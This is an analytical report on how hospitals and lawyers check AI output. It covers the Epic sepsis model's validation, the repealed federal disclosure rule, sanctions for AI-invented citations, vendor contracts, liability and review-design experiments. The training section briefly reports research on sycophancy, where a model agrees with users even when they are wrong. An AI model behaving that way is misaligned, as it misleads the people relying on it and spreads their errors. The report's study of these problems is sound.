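Even detailed figures from a vendor may not apply to a particular hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted, at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard measure of accuracy, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan. The measure is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

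The researchers also counted how often the model would have raised an alert, using a threshold within the range Epic recommended:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the stays it flagged were false alarms. It did flag 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians hadn't promptly given antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert. A hospital might consider that worthwhile if each alert took little time to check. But a nurse who had seen only the vendor's figures could easily have taken the lack of an alert to mean that a patient was safe.

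Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. The health news site STAT reported that Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data first. The Michigan results therefore describe an older version. But by recommending local training, Epic accepted that hospitals can't assume a model will be as accurate for them as it was elsewhere.

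### Audits of vendors and model developers

Better documentation might have led more hospitals to test the sepsis model. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) checked the documentation Epic gave customers for 12 of its predictive models against 220 distinct items from 15 guidelines on reporting such models. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the applicable items, with gaps in information about reliability and fairness.

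The 39% score may make the documents look worse than they are, because the guidelines differed on what was essential and a document that satisfied all of them would be too long for most readers. Some omissions also matter much more than others. A hospital doesn't need to know which programming language the developers used, but it can't judge a model sensibly without knowing how it performed on patients outside the development data.

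Vendors that build on another company's language model can disclose only what they know about that model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores model developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 41 in December 2025, with scores ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The indicators changed between the two editions, so the drop doesn't reflect only a change in developers' behaviour.

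Much of what the index covers, such as the computing power used in training, wouldn't help a doctor check a note. Information about training data and known risks is more useful to the vendor, which has to decide what to test before building the model into patient-record software. If the model developer keeps that information private, the vendor has to find the weaknesses itself or leave its customers to find them.

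### The American rule on source attributes

The US government required vendors of patient-record software to disclose more. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software, according to the Federal Register (2025).

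A rule that ONC finalised in late 2023 required certified software to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool its developer supplied. These included who had built and paid for the tool, its intended uses, the uses it wasn't meant for, its training data, its performance, and plans for monitoring it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a vendor could comply by putting the information behind a link.

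The rule covered more than sepsis alerts. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, it would probably also cover language models that the record vendor supplied and clinicians used to support decisions. A feature that only drafts visit notes fits that description less well.

ONC intended clinicians to use the information. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers. Vendors had to provide the attributes from the start of 2025, but that December ONC proposed to abolish the requirement.

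ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute. Vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. When ONC introduced the rule, it estimated that more transparency would lead hospitals to choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It later said it had found no evidence of such benefits.

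This is weak evidence that nobody used the attributes, because they had been available for less than a year and vendors had little reason to publish usage data that could undermine their case for repeal. Vendors can sometimes measure how people use record software. In the same proposal, ONC cited figures showing that Epic's customers had used another function to reconcile 66 million medications with records from elsewhere. Comparable figures for source attributes would have been much more informative, but they still wouldn't have covered a hospital committee that discussed a printed copy, or shown whether anyone made a better decision after reading it.

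The California Attorney General (2026) opposed the proposal to remove the disclosures and compared them to a nutrition label. A large majority of public comments on this part of the proposal also opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters argued that the disclosures' main readers were the hospital teams that buy, govern and monitor the tools.

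ONC finalised the removal of the disclosure requirement anyway on 26 October 2026, though it cut 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that vendors will also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date or show certifiers how they manage the tools' risks. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole package, not just the AI changes.

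The US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the removal's effective date as 28 December 2026, so the requirement still formally applied in early December. Vendors may keep publishing the information after that date, but certification will no longer depend on it.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic argues that many decision support tools fall outside FDA device review, so only the discrimination rules cover them. That slightly overstates the gap, because software must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations to stay outside device regulation, which gives vendors a reason to explain how it works. But this incentive doesn't replace a list of 31 items that every hospital could request in the same form.

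### Whether documentation helps the user or the buyer

Vendors can object that publishing more would expose trade secrets, such as prompts and training methods, for competitors to copy. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a prompt, but a weaker one for withholding error rates or known failures, which reveal little about how to build the product. A vendor may not want competitors to advertise those failures, but the patients its customers treat have a stronger interest in knowing about them.

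AI products can change too often for documentation to keep up. A performance figure from March may be wrong by June if the vendor has switched models. Frequent changes make a dated version history more useful, because a hospital needs to know when its own test results no longer apply. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update.

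Record vendors have also complained about unequal treatment. Their trade body told ONC that it was "simply unacceptable" to impose strict requirements on certified software but not on other technology companies in health care. The complaint is fair because an independent company could sell a similar tool to the same hospital without making the same disclosures. Extending the rule to everyone would also have solved the problem, but ONC said it lacked the authority. In its statement on the final rule, the trade body welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the source attributes (EHR Association, 2026).

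Users may not read documentation, and even if they do, it won't show them which outputs are wrong. Suppose a document accurately reports that 5% of an AI scribe's drafts contain a serious error. A doctor with 40 drafts would know to expect about two with serious errors, but not which ones. To find them, the doctor needs information about each draft while reviewing it, such as the part of the transcript behind a sentence or a warning that a drug isn't on the patient's medication list.

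Experiments are mixed on whether general information about a system improves individual decisions. The cadets used it, but the hiring and banking professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study followed a biased AI even after seeing how it weighed gender and nationality. General information may help most when it leads to a simple habit, such as checking the examination section after every phone call. A hospital could teach that habit in a minute without asking doctors to read the vendor's document.

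Documentation is more useful to buyers than to users, because buyers can choose a different product. Suppose one AI scribe makes an error in 42% of notes and another in 21%, roughly the range Fox and colleagues found, and doctors catch 40% of the errors from either. If each flawed note contains one error, about 25 of every 100 signed notes would contain an error with the first scribe and about 13 with the second. Doctors using the first scribe would have to catch 70% of its errors to match the second. A buyer can get the same improvement by choosing the second scribe, even if no doctor reads the documentation.

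Some hospitals did use the attributes this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on governing medical AI, requires them on the checklist for accepting a new clinical tool. It also reports that several large academic medical centres adopted the same format for models they built themselves. The regulator looked mainly for evidence that people had opened the attributes inside the record software, so it could have missed this kind of use.

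A buyer still has to test the product, as the sepsis model showed. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models, most of them from their record vendor. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. ONC reported higher figures for 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Neither survey shows how good the tests were, and a hospital could answer yes after examining only some of its models.

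Monitoring a tool in use can reveal problems missing from documentation written before its release. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. Some of these may have been difficult cases that the AI was right to leave to clinicians, but a buyer who saw that figure would know to investigate.

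Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, at members of larger health systems, and at hospitals that built their own models. These hospitals can also negotiate for the information that the federal rule used to guarantee. Small rural hospitals have less bargaining power and fewer people to run tests, so they will probably lose the most from the end of the requirement, and their doctors will have to find more of the product's weaknesses themselves.

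## Whether liability makes users check AI output

A lawyer or doctor who may have to pay for a missed error has a reason to look for it. This is an argument for relying on users to check AI output, and experiments on automation bias partly support it. Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that students with an automated aid made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in an earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, holding pilots accountable made no measurable difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

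Legal practice offers a test outside the laboratory because lawyers are personally responsible for what they file, courts publish sanctions against them, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists.

### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. Lawyers may use it, but their duty of competence requires an appropriate degree of independent verification. That degree "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by the legal data company Vaquill, 2026). Managers must also set clear policies on AI use. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts draw on it.

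The opinion lets lawyers check a tool's output less if they have already tested the tool. For example, a lawyer who has tested its summaries on a sample of contracts need not always read the whole set. An article in the National Law Review objects that the tool may have changed since the lawyer last used it. That is a good reason to repeat the test after an update, but checking everything by hand would defeat the purpose of having the tool summarise a thousand contracts.

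Courts allow less discretion over what lawyers file. When lawyers sign a filing, Rule 11 of the federal rules and similar state rules treat the signature as certifying, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the filing's legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court goes further and requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a special certificate for AI use but decided against it. Such a certificate might remind lawyers to check, but Rule 11 already makes them responsible.

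### The count of AI-invented citations

Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He had identified 712 cases worldwide by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

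The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, it is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful.

Some of the fall may also disappear as he finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases when 2025 ended, so he apparently found about 230 of those 944 later. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Decisions also come out months after the filings they discuss.

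Many of the people in the database have no professional duty to check AI output. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Britain, of which 64 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

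Among American lawyers, Vaquill counted 4 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. The rise came after *Mata v. Avianca*, the widely reported 2023 case in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases invented by ChatGPT. That looks like a failure of deterrence, but the count depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material after review × chance that a court notices and writes about it

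Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 0.4% contain an invented case, and court decisions mention half of those briefs. The database gains 200 entries. The next year, lawyers file 400,000 such briefs, only 0.2% contain an invented case, and court decisions again mention half of those. The database gains 400 entries, even though the error rate has halved. Nobody knows the number of AI-assisted filings, so the count can't show whether lawyers are checking more or less.

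It also leaves out the successes of review, where a lawyer finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, and the worst failures, where neither the judge nor the other side notices the invented case.

Not every entry records a punishment. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers recorded a professional sanction. In 158, someone had to pay money, which could include the other side's fees, and the median amount was $3,000. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check random samples of filings from courts with different penalties, including filings nobody challenged.

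### How review failed in two cases

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief in January 2026 that contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the partner who signed it chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments, assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself.

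The other side pointed out the errors, and he filed a correction the next day. It removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. As an example, the judge, Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, noted that the corrected brief still cited a case for the claim that fiduciaries almost always have a personal financial stake in the organisations they serve. That case concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and contained no such claim.

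Will held that a lawyer can't hand the duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. She later ordered the partner to pay $2,500 himself, Brinsa reports. A law firm normally shares responsibility for such violations, but she spared this one because it had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Rewarding firms for taking precautions is sensible, but the policy and training did not stop this brief. A firm that can avoid sanctions by showing that it has such measures has less reason to find out whether they work.

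In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, a California lawyer submitted 15 non-existent cases and 8 fabricated quotations. *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties and dismissal* explains that he also made superficial corrections, some of which only removed quotation marks. The court called this a cover-up and, in December 2025, ordered him to pay $15,500. A further order in March 2026 brought the total to $110,204, the largest amount Vaquill found for an American case involving lawyers. The court also dismissed the action, which hurt his clients too.

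In both cases, someone had told the lawyer exactly where to look. Opening the cited decisions would have exposed the remaining errors, but the lawyers would then have had to rewrite their arguments. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who took another shortcut. After a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotes and fined him $1,000.

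Judges often adjust the penalty to how the lawyer responds to the error. A federal district judge in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had quickly disclosed AI errors and taken full responsibility. The Fifth Circuit told another lawyer that her $2,500 penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency gives lawyers a good reason to admit mistakes, which limits the damage. But it also weakens their incentive to check before filing, because they may expect a smaller penalty if they apologize promptly.

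### Real cases that don't support the claim

Software can often detect an invented case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. A real case cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the case. Recognizing a weak argument, or one that concedes a point the client could have won, takes a lawyer who knows the dispute.

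Checking is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, so the same penalty can be enough to encourage one check but not another. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the penalty is $3,000, and checking catches every error. The penalty is Vaquill's median, and the other figures are hypothetical.

| | Does each case exist? | Does each case support the claim? |
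|---|---|---|
| Time to check 20 citations | 10 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Cost of checking | $50 | $1,000 |
| Chance that the brief contains such an error | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that someone exposes it | 50% | 20% |
| Expected penalty avoided | $75 | $60 |
| Loss to the lawyer at which checking pays | $2,000 | $50,000 |

The penalty alone justifies looking up the cases but not reading them. A careful lawyer has other reasons to read them, such as reputation, the client's interests and the risk of suspension, and the client may pay for the time. But if sanctions are the main motive, they will mostly encourage lawyers to look up the cases, which software could do.

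### Errors in legal research tools

Many lawyers expected research tools built on real legal databases to solve this problem. These tools retrieve relevant documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this approach in 2024 and published their study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They asked each tool just over 200 questions, including requests for research, questions about particular places or dates, and questions with a false premise. They scored the answers by hand.

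The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, in 43%. A lawyer who only confirmed that each cited document existed would have missed many of the legal tools' errors.

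LexisNexis replied that its promise of "hallucination-free" citations meant only that each link would lead to a real document, a much narrower promise than many lawyers would assume. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested its Practical Law tool on questions meant for a different product. The researchers then got access to Westlaw's tool and added it to the study, where it did worse. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask. Both figures could be right, because the Stanford questions included deliberate traps, but the company's tests weren't public.

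These results describe products from 2024. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The comparison did not include Lexis or Westlaw. The result supports using the tools, but it doesn't show how well lawyers catch the tools' mistakes.

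Hicks describes a November 2026 test in which Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, evaluated AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These errors can appear in a brief whose citations are real, so they could go unrecorded while Charlotin's count keeps falling as models invent fewer cases.

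Specialist tools still appear in sanctions cases. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers named a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 named a product sold to lawyers. Some people may have used AI without choosing to. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case, which apparently came from an AI answer in a web search.

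### What vendors' contracts require

Contracts from model developers and vendors commonly require users to check AI output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms required individual users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", with human review where appropriate. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. A lawyer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, less than a tenth of the median penalty.

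With an embedded feature, the duty to check output can pass through several contracts. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms required business customers to warn their users that factual claims "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". A vendor that built a drafting feature on Claude had to pass this warning on to the doctors or lawyers who used it. The terms also capped Anthropic's liability at a year's fees. GitHub's terms for Copilot likewise leave programmers responsible for any suggestions they put in their code.

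Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. They can't know whether a customer will use a paragraph in a birthday speech or a criminal appeal, and a $20 subscription is too little to cover the risk of both. The argument is weaker for a product sold for court filings or medical notes, because the vendor knows what is at stake and can price the risk. Large hospitals and law firms can negotiate better terms, but a lawyer practising alone usually has to accept the standard ones.

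None of these contracts can stop an injured patient from suing, because the patient never agreed to them.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

A doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation is liable for malpractice if a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows standard care is fairly safe from liability even if the AI recommended something better. Using AI this way limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

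Liability can also give doctors a reason to agree with the AI. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the tool had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to look again when the AI marks something, but also has reason to report a doubtful mark to be safe. When the AI marks nothing, the radiologist faces less legal risk for missing something too. The Nottingham mammography study found that readers often missed cancers in that situation.

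Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ, and can also be liable for their own mistakes in choosing, installing or maintaining software. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed hundreds of software injury cases for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 and found few that involved AI, so predictions about how courts will treat AI rest largely on cases about older software. They advised hospitals to negotiate over who pays, since vendors' contracts may shift the risk to hospitals.

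American patients have found it hard to sue software makers, partly because courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a product. One older case shows that a doctor's involvement doesn't always protect the vendor. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a surgeon used a patient record system to order continuous oxygen monitoring, but the resulting order was not continuous, and the patient suffered brain damage. Although the surgeon had completed the order, a federal appeals court revived the claim that the vendor had designed the ordering screen badly. The court didn't decide whether the vendor was at fault.

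The European Union has settled more of this by statute. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defect don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract or reduce it because somebody else, such as a doctor who missed the software's error, contributed to the harm. It may still seek a contribution from that person under national law.

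The directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a patient harmed by an invented drug allergy could have a claim, while a client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented case could not. Patients would still have to show that the software was defective. A vendor may argue that a drafting tool is reasonably safe because it comes with instructions for doctors to review every draft. Courts would then have to decide whether it is realistic to expect that review to work.

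### Which party can reduce errors most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that one aim of liability law should be to place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents that cost more than they would to prevent. Because that party may not be the person who made the last mistake, this approach partly addresses the problem of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame.

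Suppose an AI scribe sometimes drops the words "as needed" from prescriptions. Each doctor could spend an extra ten seconds per note checking for this. At 20 notes a day, 220 days a year and $100 an hour, that would cost about $1,220 per doctor a year. If the vendor could fix the fault for $500,000, the fix would cost less than a year of checking once about 410 doctors used the scribe. With 5,000 doctors, checking would cost $6.1 million a year, and the doctors would still miss some errors.

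It is therefore usually better to hold the vendor liable when an error recurs across many customers, or when software can detect it. Invented citations recur across many customers, and a legal research tool could detect them by looking up every case before showing the answer. Yet American courts hold the lawyer responsible for an invented case, and the vendor typically owes little or nothing. Competition does push vendors to improve, and Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline suggests that it has worked to some extent. But buyers notice an invented case more easily than a misdescribed one, so competition probably does less to reduce misdescriptions.

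The user can catch an error more easily than the vendor when spotting it depends on facts only the user has, such as which concessions a client would never accept. The user should also be liable for harm from using a feature for something the vendor has clearly excluded. The employer is often better placed than the user or the vendor to prevent errors caused by haste, because it decides how many notes a doctor has to sign in an afternoon.

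If bargaining were easy, it would matter less whom the law holds liable for an error. A liable hospital that could prevent the error only at great expense would pay the vendor to prevent it. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate such deals, but a patient can't bargain with the maker of an AI scribe, and a solo lawyer has little chance of changing a vendor's standard terms.

If vendors had to pay for everything, they might raise prices or withdraw useful features, and users who expected the vendor to pay might check less. Courts can avoid this drop in checking by keeping the lawyer's duty to the court intact and letting the lawyer recover only part of the loss from the vendor, so the lawyer still has a reason to read the cases.

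Dividing the cost this way requires evidence about what caused each error, and the vendor holds much of that evidence. A doctor can't prove that an AI scribe misheard a sentence if the vendor has deleted the recording. Under the EU directive, courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and a product is presumed defective if the company refuses.

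## Whether training and software design improve review

Penalties encourage people to check, but they don't make errors easier to find. Training might help by teaching reviewers how a tool fails, and software design might help by putting the evidence beside each claim. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, and one of the most widely recommended did badly in a recent trial.

### Training

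People can be much better at catching a tool's failures if they have seen it fail in training than if they have only been told that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only about half saw it fail during training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail.

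The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault (22% compared with 18%), probably because everyone else had learned the same lesson from the first one. The training also didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and both groups did about equally badly. A fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the readings they needed to disprove it.

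An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but apparently watched no more closely for faults the aid had missed. By analogy, a doctor who has seen an AI scribe record a nonexistent allergy may check more carefully for false entries without getting better at noticing omissions. Training would therefore have to include each kind of error that matters.

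Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Their conclusion fits the findings on wrong diagnoses better than those on missed alarms.

There is less evidence on training people to review language models, and much of it lacks an untrained group. In the trial in Pakistan, for example, all 44 physicians had taken the same course. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) gave 60 people either general training in prompting or training about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The models' advice improved because it copied fewer of the users' mistakes, but errors still spread. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested doctors before and after a course on using AI, and the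 share who considered well-used AI more than 80% accurate nearly tripled. They may have been right, but a course meant to make doctors check more carefully could have the opposite effect if it mainly raised their trust.

Two experiments with school pupils included an untrained group. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how pupils used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. For the other experiment, this report relies on a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor. According to that summary, high-school students who had taken a short lesson were no better than untrained students at rejecting ChatGPT's wrong advice, and they ignored more of its good advice.

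None of these studies compared how many errors trained and untrained professionals catch in drafted notes or briefs. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply by giving doctors practice drafts containing the errors its own AI scribe makes, then comparing the errors they catch with those caught by colleagues still waiting for the course. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this kind of practice, using deliberately wrong AI advice. Until someone tests it on AI drafts, the evidence for it comes mainly from small experiments with simulated machinery.

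### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing requires users to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, and is meant to reduce anchoring. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues reported in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance on AI, and other researchers have recommended it since.

The most relevant medical test is less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its answers so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound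 on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave the physicians another clue that something was wrong.

Half the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten sounds to 58% in the last ten. Afterwards, 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

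The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so accuracy there is the share of its errors that physicians caught. Physicians who judged first caught 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. This doesn't establish that cognitive forcing does harm, because the gap of 12.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14, with only 24 people in each group and large differences among the people in each group. The two groups also did about equally well over the whole experiment. But the researchers had expected judging first to help, and they found no sign that it did.

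Cognitive forcing makes users form their own opinion, but they still have to decide whether to believe it or the AI's. The physicians who judged first had a good answer to compare with the AI's, and their unaided accuracy held roughly steady. But in the later blocks they gave up enough correct answers to end up less accurate than they had been alone. Their confidence in their first answers also fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

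Few products would fail as quickly or completely as this one. Also, listening to a heart sound on headphones is a small part of an examination, and a doctor with the patient in the room would have other evidence.

First judgements may still be useful to the organisation, even if they don't help the person who makes them. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then studying what changed. Suppose that physicians working alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 30% of recordings if it were right 90% of the time, and on 75% if it were always wrong. Software that tracked these disagreements could raise an alarm long before most physicians noticed a problem.

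Cognitive forcing is time-consuming for drafted documents, because a doctor who must commit to a full version of the note before seeing the draft has to write the whole note. A quicker design would ask the doctor for the diagnosis and plan in a few words before the draft opens, then highlight any conflict with the draft. This could catch a tentative diagnosis that the model had recorded as firm, but it would miss errors outside the diagnosis and plan, such as a wrong allergy.

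### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation helps reviewers if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. If a legal research tool quotes the sentence it relies on, a lawyer can compare the claim with its source in a minute. If the tool instead writes a fluent paragraph about why its answer is right, the lawyer has more to read but no independent evidence.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested written reasoning and text highlighting as aids for tutoring decisions. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while highlighting had no notable effect. Highlighting at least shows people where the evidence is, but not what to look for in it.

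Professional knowledge may protect against persuasive explanations. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those figures are percentage points, explanations would improve laypeople's average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time, even though they made its errors harder to catch. Physicians didn't follow the same pattern, but experience doesn't protect completely, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse after reading flawed advice.

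AI features can also help users review output by expressing uncertainty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the wording. These phrases need to appear where the model is more likely to be wrong, because users would soon find a warning on every sentence as easy to ignore as the standard notice that AI can make mistakes.

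For an AI scribe, the most useful explanation is probably a link from each sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript it came from. With the scribe that described a patient's rash under "physical examination" after a phone call, a doctor could click on that sentence and see the clinician telling the patient that an examination wasn't possible, instead of having to remember the call or search the whole transcript.

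Links to the transcript have three gaps:

- **Omissions.** A missing allergy has no sentence to click on. The software would also need to mark parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use.
- **Mistakes in the transcript.** If speech recognition misheard the name of a drug, the link leads to the same wrong name. The doctor needs the audio to find the error.
- **False reassurance.** A row of links looks like evidence even if nobody opens them, and a link can lead to a passage that doesn't support the sentence.

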